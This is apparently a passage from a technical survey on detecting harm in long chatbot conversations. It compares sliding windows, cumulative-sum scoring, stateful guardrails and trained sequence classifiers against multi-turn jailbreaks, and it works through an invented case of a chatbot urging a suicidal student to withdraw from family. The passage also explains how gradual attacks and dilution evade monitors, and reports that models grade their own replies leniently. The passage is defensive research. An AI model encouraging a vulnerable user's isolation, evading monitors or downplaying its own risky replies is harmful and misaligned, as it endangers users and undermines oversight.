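| User messages per window | Attacks written by people, Llama 3.1 | Gradual automated attacks, Llama 3.1 | Attacks written by people, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
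| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

With Llama 3.1 as the underlying model, shorter windows worked better against attacks written by people, for all six attack tactics that had enough examples to compare. In conversations with at least seven user messages, windows of one or two messages scored 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the full history. Sheta and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution, which is consistent with *LongGuard*. With Qwen2.5, the full history scored highest, but every score was so close to chance that this is weak evidence about the best window size.

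The results were worse for gradual attacks, in which no single message gives the attack away. Longer windows did not help, and the scores fell below chance, which means that the detector usually rated the attacks as more harmless than ordinary chat. The user messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful content usually appeared in the model's replies, which this detector never reads. It would also miss the harm at turns 181 to 186, which is in what the chatbot writes. A classifier that reads both sides of the conversation might benefit from longer windows.

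The choice of harmless conversations also affects the results. A three-message window scored 0.98 against the attacks written by people when a language model had written the harmless conversations, but 0.76 when the harmless conversations were real.

### Fifty lines of game chat

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues studied what harmful chat gets past the platform's own filter. They collected about two million chat messages from public servers of four games on Roblox, which is popular with children. For practical reasons, they had to choose a window size, and they grouped the messages into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines each.

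They give three reasons for using fifty-line blocks. Fifty lines are enough to show who is answering whom and how a speaker's intentions develop. A block this size is also short enough for a language model to process and a person to check by hand. Short blocks also make a model less likely to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

On 2,000 blocks that the researchers had labelled by hand, the best of four language models found 71.4% of the unsafe ones, but only 31.4% of its flags were correct. Roblox had already filtered the chat, which removed much of the obvious abuse. The figures cover only blocks of this size, so they don't show whether 30 or 100 lines would have been better.

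The study makes a good case against judging messages one at a time. When the filter masked players' words, they often split the blocked word or request over several lines so that each fragment looked harmless. Requests for contact details and moves towards meeting in person could also usually be recognised only across several messages. Kaushik and colleagues therefore recommend judging a window of messages, though they warn that doing this continuously for millions of users could be too expensive.

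This is consistent with the success of one-message windows in the test on Llama 3.1. A user message to a chatbot is often a complete request, while a line of game chat may be a single word or letter. Fifty such lines may hold less text than a few of the student's turns. They also come from many players talking at once, so the 50-line figure doesn't apply to conversations between one person and a chatbot. An operator would do better to ask how many turns the harm usually spans, then use the containment rule to choose a window length and stride.

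### Harm that spans more than a window

Some harm spans more turns than any reasonable window can hold. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepContext* that an attacker can defeat a sliding window by spreading the attack over more turns than the window holds, and that a size that works against some attacks may fail against others. The same problem arises when nobody is trying to evade review. The student's question about a medicine at turn 120 and the disclosure at turn 150 span 31 turns. With a stride of five, the operator would need a 35-turn window to be sure of containing both, and those two turns would make up less than 6% of it. For turns 20 and 180, the window would have to be 165 turns long and the two turns would make up about 1% of it, so dilution would be almost as bad as in the full transcript.

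In Albrethsen and colleagues' own test, however, windows did no worse than whole conversations. They ran four language models on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, once with the entire conversation and once with only the last five turns. With the five-turn window, F1 rose from 42% to 51% for Llama Guard 4, from 58% to 65% for GPT-5 nano and from 65% to 67% for Granite Guardian, and stayed at 51% for Qwen3Guard.

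These conversations were too short to test the objection properly. The median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation four, so a five-turn window covered at least half of the harmless ones in full. The paper's own detector, which keeps a memory across turns, reached 84%. Windows may therefore miss something useful, but the detector was also trained differently from the four models.

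Overlap helps only when harm straddles a window boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier for user prompts, reads long inputs in windows of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 512 and flags the input if any window is unsafe. By the containment rule, any passage of up to 513 tokens lies wholly inside one window. Each of the student's 300-token turns would therefore fit inside a window, but some pairs of neighbouring turns would not. Two turns that are further apart than the window is long never appear in the same window, however much the windows overlap.

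To help the classifier connect turns that are further apart, the operator could add 17 windows of 40 turns, with a stride of ten, to the 39 windows of ten turns, for 56 judgements in all. Any stretch of up to 31 turns would fit entirely within at least one of the longer windows, and the window covering turns 111 to 150 includes both the medicine question and the disclosure. The classifier would still have to connect two turns that make up 5% of the text and have 29 other turns between them. Even a 40-turn window would show only part of a push away from the family that lasted a hundred turns.

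The operator could also put a short note about the earlier conversation at the start of each window. Before turns 181 to 190, for example, the note might record that the user expressed a wish to die at turn 150. A sentence or two would add little text to the window, and it would give the classifier the context to recognize that replies encouraging this user to withdraw from their family are especially dangerous.

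There is some indirect evidence that a classifier can work from a much shorter version of a conversation. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained classifiers on conversations compressed into a single message. The best one detected 93.8% of attacks while reading an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. That detection rate doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the classifier would flag, and the classifier read the compressed conversation by itself, not as an introduction to a window.

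Compression at the same rate would also be too weak for the student's conversation. The 180 turns before the harm hold 54,000 tokens, which would shrink to about 2,900, nearly as many as the ten-turn window holds. The harmful share would fall from 60% to about 31%. The note therefore has to be selective, and the model writing it has to predict which details will matter later. At turn 130, a medicine question that looked like coursework would seem unimportant. When the user makes the disclosure twenty turns later, the question is outside the ten-turn window and probably missing from the note too.

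## Scoring each turn and adding up the scores

A window and a note about earlier turns can each hold only a limited amount of text, but a number takes up almost no room. A system can therefore give each turn a risk score as it happens and carry a running score through the whole conversation. Faint signs of harm can then add up however far apart they are, even if the classifier reads only one turn at a time.

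### Scores in place of verdicts

A turn-level score $x_t$ is a number that rates the risk in turn $t$. It may be the probability a classifier assigns to the label "unsafe", or a grade from 1 to 10 that a language model gives using a written scale. The operator decides whether to score the user's message, the reply or both together. The example below scores the replies because they contain the harm in the student's conversation.

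The system has to keep each reply's score, because the running score depends on differences that a verdict discards. With a threshold of 0.5, replies that score 0.45 and 0.05 are both labelled "safe". Six scores of about 0.4 in a row are unusual in a conversation where most replies get 0.10, but six "safe" verdicts would not show this.

Suppose the replies at turns 177 to 186 score 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.35, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.45. The other 190 replies average 0.10, and none scores above 0.25. The harmful replies get middling scores because they sound sympathetic.

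### Maximum, mean and moving average

The simplest rule takes the highest score so far:

$$M_t = \max(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, this rule never triggers an alarm, because the highest score in the conversation is 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would trigger an alarm at turn 184, but also in every harmless conversation with a reply that scores at least 0.45. False alarms are more likely in long conversations. If each harmless reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the threshold, and replies are independent, a harmless conversation of 200 turns has an 18% chance of triggering the alarm.

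The mean, as before, buries a short harmful stretch:

$$\bar{x}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t.$$

The mean for the student's conversation is 0.11, against 0.10 for an uneventful one. A mean can hide a failure even in a short chat. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a test in which a 17-year-old discloses self-harm to GPT-4o. The model's average score for recognising the crisis was 6.76, but its score fell to 3.6 in the early turns of the disclosure. Scores routinely returned to between 9 and 10 near the end of such tests, when the crisis was resolving, and this pulled the averages up.

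A plain sum doesn't help, because it grows with every harmless turn. The student's 200 replies add up to 22.05, and a harmless conversation of 230 turns scoring 0.10 each adds up to 23.

An exponentially weighted average gives recent turns more weight:

$$E_t = \lambda x_t + (1 - \lambda) E_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, a score's influence falls by 30% at each later turn, and after ten turns it is 3% of its starting value. If the average is 0.10 before turn 177, it rises to 0.34 by turn 184, so an alarm level of 0.30 would catch the harm by then. The average can miss risk that is steady and low. If every reply scored 0.28, the average would settle at 0.28 and never reach the alarm level.

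In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) makes this objection to weighted averages in general. They settle at the level of the individual scores no matter how many turns there are, so a persistent 20-turn attack scores the same as one suspicious turn. His formula combines the highest turn score with how persistent the risk is and how many kinds of risk appear. On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. However, the two sets came from different collections, so differences in style may have made them easier to tell apart.

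### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, which statisticians call CUSUM, deals with steady low risk by subtracting a fixed allowance $k$ at every turn and adding up what remains:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

The alarm goes off when the sum $S_t$ reaches a level $h$. A score above $k$ raises the sum and a score below $k$ lowers it, but never below zero. Without that floor, 176 quiet turns could build up a large negative sum, which high scores from later harmful turns would have to offset before the alarm could go off.

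The table follows the student's conversation with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 0.5$.

| Turn | Score | Score minus $k$ | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 178 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 179 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.30 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 181 | 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.15 |
| 182 | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.30 |
| 183 | 0.35 | +0.10 | 0.40 |
| 184 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.60 (alarm) |
| 185 | 0.40 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
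| 186 | 0.45 | +0.20 | 0.95 |

The alarm comes at turn 184, three turns after the harm begins and in time to prevent the last two harmful replies. No single score reaches 0.5.

### Delay against false alarms

Both settings affect how soon the alarm comes and how often it is wrong. Suppose the pharmacy student from the earlier example now spends the afternoon on overdose treatment. Every reply is harmless, but each one scores 0.30 because of the subject.

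| $k$ | $h$ | Alarm in the harmful conversation | Alarm in the pharmacy student's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | Turn 182 | After 4 turns |
| 0.15 | 1.0 | Turn 184 | After 7 turns |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Turn 182 | After 5 turns |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Turn 184 | After 10 turns |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | Never | After 20 turns |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | Turn 186 | Never |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | Never | Never |

Only scores above the allowance $k$ raise the sum. To keep the pharmacy student's sum from rising at all, $k$ must be at least 0.30, but at 0.35 the sum barely rises during the harmful replies. The usual choice is halfway between the typical harmless score and the typical harmful score, which are 0.10 and 0.40 here, giving a $k$ of 0.25.

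The level $h$ sets how much evidence the alarm requires. Once the harm has begun, the sum rises by about 0.15 a turn, so reaching 0.5 takes roughly $0.5 / 0.15 \approx 3.3$ turns, and the alarm comes at the fourth harmful reply. Doubling $h$ would double that delay, but the average time between false alarms would much more than double, because it grows roughly exponentially with $h$. This exponential growth depends on harmless scores averaging below $k$ and varying independently from turn to turn, and the pharmacy student's scores meet neither condition. Choosing an alarm level for a whole service is a separate problem, because it depends on how rare harm is among all users.

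No single value of $k$ suits every pattern. If a push away from the family were spread over a hundred turns at 0.20 each, a sum with $k = 0.25$ would stay at zero, while one with $k = 0.15$ would reach 0.5 after ten turns. Scattered harm can also go undetected, because a reply that scores 0.45 adds only 0.20 when $k$ is 0.25, and two replies that score 0.10 cancel that increase.

*SafeDream* (2026) applies the cumulative sum to jailbreaks and cites a 1986 proof that this method gives the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the operator knows how scores are distributed before and after the change, and that each turn adds exactly the right measure of evidence. A classifier's raw score is not guaranteed to be that measure. *SafeDream* first converts each score $r_t$ to log-odds, $\log\big(r_t/(1-r_t)\big)$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1,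 so one overconfident score can outweigh many moderate ones. With a harmless baseline of 0.10, a single turn at the highest score that *SafeDream* allows adds about as much as nine turns at 0.40.

*SafeDream* also sets the allowance equal to the average log-odds of harmless conversations, so that harmless turns should cancel out and keep the sum near zero. But the sum still fluctuates, and because the floor stops it from falling below zero, it tends to drift upwards in a long conversation. An operator with 200-turn conversations would need an allowance somewhat above the harmless average, so that harmless turns lower the sum on average.

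### Turn scores in 810 simulated conversations

The student's scores are invented, and the cumulative sum works on them because the risk rises and stays up. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how turn scores change when a chatbot talks to a vulnerable user. In their framework, SIM-VAIL, a language model plays the user, following one of 30 profiles. Each profile pairs a vulnerability (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief or to become the user's main source of support.

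The simulated user tried to draw each of nine chatbots into an unsafe reply. Three runs for each pairing of profile and chatbot produced 810 conversations with a total of 6,329 turns. A conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. The median length was eight turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each message and its reply from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, without seeing the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as a whole.

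Concerning behaviour increased with each turn, steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with the others. The same chatbots behaved less concerningly with simulated users who had no mental-health condition, so behaviour depended on the user's profile as well as the chatbot.

The researchers sorted the 810 sequences of scores into four types:

- Low risk, with almost no escalation.
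- Gradual escalation, with scores that climbed turn by turn.
- Early escalation, with scores that jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- Recovery, with scores that rose and then fell.

A cumulative sum suits gradual escalation. When the scores jump early, a maximum would work as well and might catch the escalation sooner. Recovery is harder to handle, because a cumulative sum falls slowly over several turns after the chatbot has corrected itself. The types also overlap. The four groups scored only 0.32 on a measure of separation with a maximum of 1, barely above the 0.31 for three groups.

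Stopping conversations at the first failure may exaggerate the rise. The last turn then tends to be the worst, so scores seem to rise even if failures occur at random. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested part of this problem by continuing 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average whole-conversation score increased by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations stayed in the same group. The four patterns therefore don't depend much on the early stop, but the test doesn't show how much of the rise before that point comes from the stopping rule.

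### Agreement between turn scores, whole conversations and doctors

In these short conversations, the average of the turn scores correlated with the whole-conversation score at $r = 0.87$, so the mean ranked conversations much as a full reading did. The chatbots differed widely, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was rarely concerning, to Grok-4, which often was, and an average easily preserves such differences. A brief failure affects the average less in a long conversation, since two bad turns out of eight are a quarter of the turns averaged, while six out of 200 are 3%. The correlation doesn't show whether either method would catch such a failure near the end of a long conversation.

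To check the turn scores against human judgement, the researchers asked 27 doctors in Britain and the United States to rate 375 of the turns. A doctor's ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49. Two doctors who rated the same turn agreed slightly less well, at 0.41. The automated judge therefore matched a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but neither figure is high. Seventeen of the doctors didn't give a specialty, and none of the other ten was a psychiatrist, so specialists might have agreed more closely. One psychiatrist, who co-wrote the study, rated whole conversations and agreed more closely with the automated scores, at 0.73.

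A cumulative sum can tolerate some of this noise, because random errors that make one turn's score too high and another's too low partly cancel. A consistent error builds up with every turn. Weilnhammer and colleagues found one when four models graded conversations that included their own. On average, a model scored its own replies 0.9 points lower for concerning behaviour than the other three did. In a cumulative sum, that has the same effect as raising the allowance $k$ by 0.9 points on the ten-point scale. An operator who uses the same model to chat and to score the chat might miss a slow build-up for this reason alone. The turn scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its own replies in the study may also be too low.

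### Intervening at the first high score

An early alarm is useful only if it can lead to a useful response. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by returning, in each conversation, to the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. They give the number of suitable conversations as 518 in one part of the paper and 482 in another.

In one test, they reworded the user message that came just before that reply to make it calmer, then had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was less concerning. In real use nobody can rewrite what the user says, so the result mainly shows that the chatbot was reacting to the latest message.

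The other test is closer to something an operator could do. A model rewrote the chatbot's own reply to make it safer, and the conversation then continued separately from the original and the rewritten reply. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite. Over five further turns, the difference averaged 0.41 points out of ten, with no clear sign of fading.

That effect is small, but it came from changing a single reply, and it lasted. It supports Weilnhammer and colleagues' suggestion that a classifier could score each reply before the user sees it and trigger a safer version. The test provides less evidence about accumulated scores. It intervened when one reply scored 7 or above, which amounts to a maximum rule, and the student's replies, which stay below the middle of their scale, would never have triggered it. Nobody has used this method to show whether intervening when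 moderate scores build up, before any reply turns openly bad, would do more good.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users who were trying to provoke a failure, in conversations a twentieth as long as the student's. Doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages plausible or genuine. But a real user might discuss ordinary matters for weeks between two worrying exchanges, and ten turns of steady pressure can't show how turn scores behave over that time.

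### Drift, disclosure and refusals

A single harm score may miss signs that become visible only as a trend. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define conversational risk accumulation as harm in a conversation where every turn scores below the threshold but the history gives the harm away. The student's turns 181 to 186, none of which reaches 0.5, would qualify. Their framework tracks three signals at each turn:

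- Drift, $S_1$, is the distance in meaning between the user's opening purpose and a summary of the conversation now. It equals one minus the cosine similarity of the two texts, after a language model has turned each into a list of numbers.
- Information build-up, $S_2$, measures how much the chatbot has revealed about each person or organisation, with more weight for sensitive facts. The framework squares the share of a profile that the chatbot has filled in, so a nearly complete profile counts far more than one stray fact.
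- Falling refusals, $S_3$, is the downward slope in the chatbot's refusals over the last six turns.

After rescaling drift and the refusal trend to run from 0 to 1, the framework adds the three with fixed weights:

$$\text{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\tilde{S}_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\tilde{S}_3(t).$$

The conversation's score is the highest value that this weighted sum reaches at any turn.

Mishra and colleagues tested the framework on 1,200 generated conversations with eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and each harmless one matched a harmful one in length and topic. They then reworded the conversations to make the test harder. The last set contained 750 gradual attacks written by people and 222 real harmless chats, all with three user turns. The table again gives the chance that a harmful conversation scores higher than a harmless one. The simple alternative takes the highest drift score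 and ignores the other two signals.

| Test set | Weighted sum of three signals | Highest drift score |
|---|---|---|
| Generated conversations | 0.598 | 0.553 |
| Reworded conversations | 0.569 | 0.616 |
| Attacks written by people | 0.063 | 0.616 |

The weighted sum does slightly better on the first set, though the difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, and worse on the other two. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations in the first set, either method would have to flag two thirds of the harmless ones. On the attacks written by people, the weighted sum ranked the conversations in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

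The generated conversations show how that can happen. In those where the user collects facts about a person, the harmless versions were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the harmful ones were about fictional people. The harmless versions contained more recognisable names and places, so the information signal gave them higher risk scores. The weighted sum also ranked conversations backwards on a set with the same human-written attacks. Mishra and colleagues attribute that result to drift, because real chats change topic more. But drift alone scored 0.616 on almost the same data, so the information signal is probably the cause there too.

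They acknowledge the result and keep the weighted sum only to see which signals are active. A small neural network trained on the same signals did much better, at 0.919 on the attacks written by people. Judging the full transcript also worked well on these short conversations, and GPT-4o-mini separated the generated ones perfectly.

Mishra and colleagues didn't test the maximum or the sum of ordinary harm scores from a safety classifier. The "maximum" in the table is the maximum of the drift signal. The three signals also don't fit the student's case. The chatbot reveals nothing sensitive about anyone, and it hasn't refused anything that it could later agree to. Only the drift signal could respond when the conversation moves from coursework to family, and it would respond in much the same way to a move from chemistry to football.

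### Turn scores combined with a reading of the history

THRD, a defence against jailbreaks, draws on more than turn scores. At every turn, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe it, a language model rates the current request from 1 to 5. Another check reads the conversation so far and decides whether it is heading towards harm. A third decides, in selected cases, whether the chatbot's latest reply might help with something harmful later. The system combines the rating $R_i$ with the two other judgements from the previous turn:

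$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2 + \beta J_r^2}.$$

$J_h$ is the history check and $J_r$ is the reply check. Each is zero if the check found nothing and a fixed value $\gamma$ if it gave a warning. The bracket shrinks as $R_i$ grows, so past warnings matter most when the current request looks mild. For illustration, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, a request rated 2 scores 2 after a clean history and about 4.1 after two warnings.

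The system answers normally when the score is at most 2.0, answers more carefully when it is above 2.0 and up to 3.5, and refuses when it is higher. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation. It also adds a penalty when the score hasn't fallen over three turns. Under the formula as written, three equal scores meet that condition, so a calm and steady conversation would get the penalty too.

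Ma and colleagues tested THRD against two automated attack methods on two small open models. THRD cut the attack success rate from 73–100% without a defence to 0.2–4.0%. It raised each model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers also applied two defences built for single messages afresh at each turn. These protected the models less consistently, and one let through 63.5% of the attacks in one test.

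In the hardest test on Llama 3, 86.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 33.3% with only THRD's turn ratings, and 1.6% with the full system. Using only the turn ratings is close to taking a simple maximum, since a single rating above the threshold blocks the rest of the conversation. The full system therefore did much better than a near-maximum rule, at least against one attack on one model. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with a sum of turn ratings.

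The arithmetic contributes little of this. Replacing the square-root formula with a weighted sum or a maximum of the two warnings still kept the share of successful attacks below 2%. The improvement came mostly from the extra reading. $F_i$ carries no running total from turn to turn, although its stated aim is to model risk as it accumulates. The history check rereads the whole conversation each time, and shuffling the order of past turns before that check raised the attack success rate only from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

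The attacks in the hardest test lasted at most seven turns, and THRD caught nearly all of them within the first three, so the result is hard to carry over to 200 turns. A history check on the student's conversation would also face dilution, like any other classifier that reads a full transcript. Permanent refusal is a further risk, because one mistaken rating would block a harmless user for the rest of a long conversation. Ma and colleagues measured false refusals on single requests, so their figures don't show how often this would happen.

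### Meaning that no single score contains

A rule that uses only the scores cannot distinguish between two conversations with the same series of scores. This applies to the maximum, the mean, the moving average and the cumulative sum.

Suppose the system scores the user's messages as well as the replies, and a student's question about a medicine at turn 120 gets 0.10. Another student asks about photosynthesis at turn 120 and also gets 0.10. At turn 150, both students say they wish to die, and both messages score 0.95. The two running figures are identical, although the medicine question makes the first conversation more urgent. No choice of $k$ or $h$ can distinguish the two conversations, because the scores don't record how the earlier message relates to the later one.

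Adding up scores helps only when individual turns carry at least a faint signal, as the sympathetic-sounding replies at turns 181 to 186 do. In the tests by Sheta and colleagues, scoring one user message at a time did no better than chance against gradual automated attacks with one model, so adding up those scores would mostly have added up noise.

SIM-VAIL's turn scores have this limit by design. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored each exchange alone so that a change in the score would reflect a change in the chatbot's behaviour at that moment. They acknowledge that such scores can't show how earlier turns alter the meaning of later ones. They write that scoring each turn together with the conversation so far would address this, but would require the judge to process many more long inputs.

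Including context in each score can also make the running sum count the same reply more than once. Suppose that each score reflects the latest ten turns, and that one borderline reply raises every score that includes it to 0.35. When $k$ is 0.25, that reply adds 0.10 to the sum on each of ten turns, for a total of 1.0. To prevent this from triggering an alert, the operator would have to raise $h$ or score windows that don't overlap.

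Even with context, the question at turn 120 still counts as 0.10 in the sum after the disclosure, unless the system rescores that turn.

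## Classifiers trained on the sequence of turns

The medicine question and the photosynthesis question both score 0.10, but a trained classifier can treat them differently if it receives more than one number per turn. It converts each message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the message is about, and learns from labelled conversations which combinations of messages are associated with harm. Because the two questions have different embeddings, the wish to die at turn 150 can raise the risk score more after the medicine question than after the photosynthesis question.

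A sequence classifier must be trained on thousands of labelled conversations, while the cumulative sum and THRD's formula need no training. The classifier may also learn accidental features of its training data instead of signs of harm.

Some evidence suggests that a classifier could learn from the sequence of turns. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined how language models represent conversations internally. Harmful and harmless conversations were easiest to tell apart when the model had read the whole conversation so far, and easier in the middle and late turns than in the early ones. Removing the history or compressing everything into one message generally made them harder to tell apart.

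### A memory that changes with every message

DeepContext, the detector that Albrethsen and colleagues compared with five-turn windows, never rereads the conversation. It keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per turn:

1. A version of BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it, converts the user's latest message into an embedding. It gives more weight to words that help to identify attacks.
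2. A gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network with a memory, combines this embedding with the memory from the previous turn. The memory is a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. A final classifier reads the new memory and the latest embedding together and returns a probability of harm.

The final classifier receives the embedding directly so that one openly harmful message can trigger an alarm even if the memory smooths it over.

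The update in the second step is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory after turn $t$, $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed replacement based on the latest message and part of the old memory, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This is the exponentially weighted average from the previous section, except that instead of using a fixed weight $\lambda$, the network computes new weights $z_t$ at every turn, one for each entry.

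Suppose one entry registers the medicine question at turn 120. If $z_t$ for that entry is 0.1 at each later turn, only 4% of the signal remains at turn 150, compared with 74% if $z_t$ is 0.01. Training can teach the network to keep such an entry almost unchanged, but only if remembering something for thirty turns improves its predictions on the training conversations. Half of the attacks in the test set had seven turns or fewer, so the results provide little evidence about memory over thirty turns.

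DeepContext also doesn't process the chatbot's replies. In turns 181 to 186, its input would include only the student's responses to the chatbot's encouragement to withdraw from their family.

Albrethsen and colleagues trained the detector on 437,058 sequences, about a fifth of them malicious. The sequences included single messages and full conversations, some written by people and some by language models. The training formula multiplies the usual penalty by $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, to give hard cases more weight relative to easy ones. An example with $p = 0.9$ counts for 1% of its usual weight, and one with $p = 0.5$ for 25%.

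The table compares DeepContext with four other classifiers on the 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations from the window test. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is small, like DeepContext, but has no memory. The other three are much larger language models that reread recent turns each time.

| Classifier | Recall | Precision | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 4 ms |
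| Granite Guardian | 57% | 83% | 125 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 65% | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 84% | 64 ms |

DeepContext's false-alarm rate, calculated from its recall and precision, is about 3.5%. (The paper's discussion also gives a second time for Granite Guardian, 1,430 ms, without explaining why the two differ.) On average, DeepContext flagged attacks after 4.24 turns and Qwen3Guard after 3.12. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that Qwen3Guard was faster because it mainly caught the obvious attacks, which are easy to catch early.

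The DeepContext paper concludes that a memory helps more than a larger model, but its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. DeepContext was trained on examples from three of the collections used for testing, though not on the test conversations themselves. The other classifiers had no such training. A version of DeepContext with the same training but no memory would have been a better comparison. The attacks were also typically longer than the harmless conversations. A network with a memory can in effect count turns, so it might gain something from length alone.

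### Messages first, then the conversation

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a classifier that processes both sides of the conversation at two levels. At the lower level, a language model with 278 million parameters processes each message separately, up to a limit of 256 tokens, with a marker for whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. The model produces one embedding that summarizes the message and one for each token.

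The upper level is a smaller network with four layers, which reads the summaries in order. It adds to each one a signal for its position and its speaker. In every layer, the network does two things:

- It compares the summaries with each other, which can reveal a pattern such as a return to a topic that the chatbot had refused to discuss.
- It looks back at the token embeddings, so that it can use a particular phrase that the summary of a message has lost.

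The network then combines everything into one embedding for the conversation and converts it into a probability of harm. This design needs far fewer comparisons than reading the conversation as one text, because it compares tokens only within their own message. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, this reduces the comparisons per layer from about 37.7 million to about 1.6 million.

Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on 98,626 conversations, about half of them harmful, and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations, for an F1 of 93.94%. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship Opus model at the time, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. The paper reports an F1 of 86.91% for Opus 4.7, but the F1 calculated from the model's recall and precision is 84.0%, so the classifier's lead may be ten points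 instead of the reported seven.

The comparison gives the trained classifier an advantage because its training data included harmless conversations from the same public collections as the test set and several of the same types of generated attack. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared a beginning or an ending with a training conversation, but that doesn't remove similarities in style. Opus 4.7 is a general-purpose model that was not trained on these collections for the task. The result therefore shows that a small specialised classifier can beat a frontier model on familiar kinds of attack, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

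A stronger test of the design keeps the lower level the same and changes how the upper level combines the messages.

| How the messages are combined | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Token embeddings only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Comparison between summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Both | 92.1% | 2.8% |

All four versions had the same training data, so the jump from 75.6% to 92.1% comes from how the classifier combines messages. This is the best evidence in these studies that learning how turns relate works better than averaging them. Comparing the summaries accounts for most of the recall. Looking back at the tokens nearly halves the false alarms, which often came from harmless instructional conversations that develop step by step, as attacks do.

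### Long conversations and a limit of 24 messages

The paper's title refers to detection in long conversations, but the median test conversation had eight messages, or four turns as counted here. The longest had 102 messages, and the classifier keeps only the latest 24. Applied to the student's finished conversation, it would cover roughly turns 189 to 200 and miss the harm at turns 181 to 186. An operator could run it again after every user message, but it would then be a twelve-turn sliding window with a better classifier, and the medicine question would have left the window long before turn 150.

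Hu and colleagues also drop the chatbot's final reply before classifying a conversation. In live use, their classifier would therefore receive the reply at turn 181 only after the student had read and answered it.

The benchmark includes 268 long conversations with a harmful message inserted near the end and 278 long harmless ones. Accuracy could therefore be measured by conversation length, but Hu and colleagues don't report it. They do report that at the 21st message, the classifier's attention to individual tokens was 16 times as high in attacks as in harmless conversations. This is consistent with the classifier having learned to look for late harm, but it doesn't show that it classified long conversations correctly. Many of the generated attacks also place the harmful message late, so the classifier may have learned a pattern specific to the benchmark.

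*Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (2026) tested the effect of length, but on a tiny scale. When its detector read only the first three turns of five-turn conversations, F1 on the test set fell to 74%. Also rewording the messages should have made the task harder, but F1 rose to 86%, so the test was probably too small to measure the effect reliably.

### The reply that completes the harm

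A harmful request spread over several turns may consist entirely of questions that an ordinary student could ask, yet the answers can add up to something dangerous. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, trained a detector called TurnGate to find the earliest turn at which the next reply would complete the information needed for a harmful act. TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the latest user message and the chatbot's draft reply, then either passes or blocks the reply before it is delivered.

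Write $x_t$ for everything that TurnGate reads at turn $t$, and $g$ for the harmful goal. Let $\text{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equal 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with the information in $x_t$, and 0 otherwise. The target is

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

and it is infinite if the conversation never contains enough.

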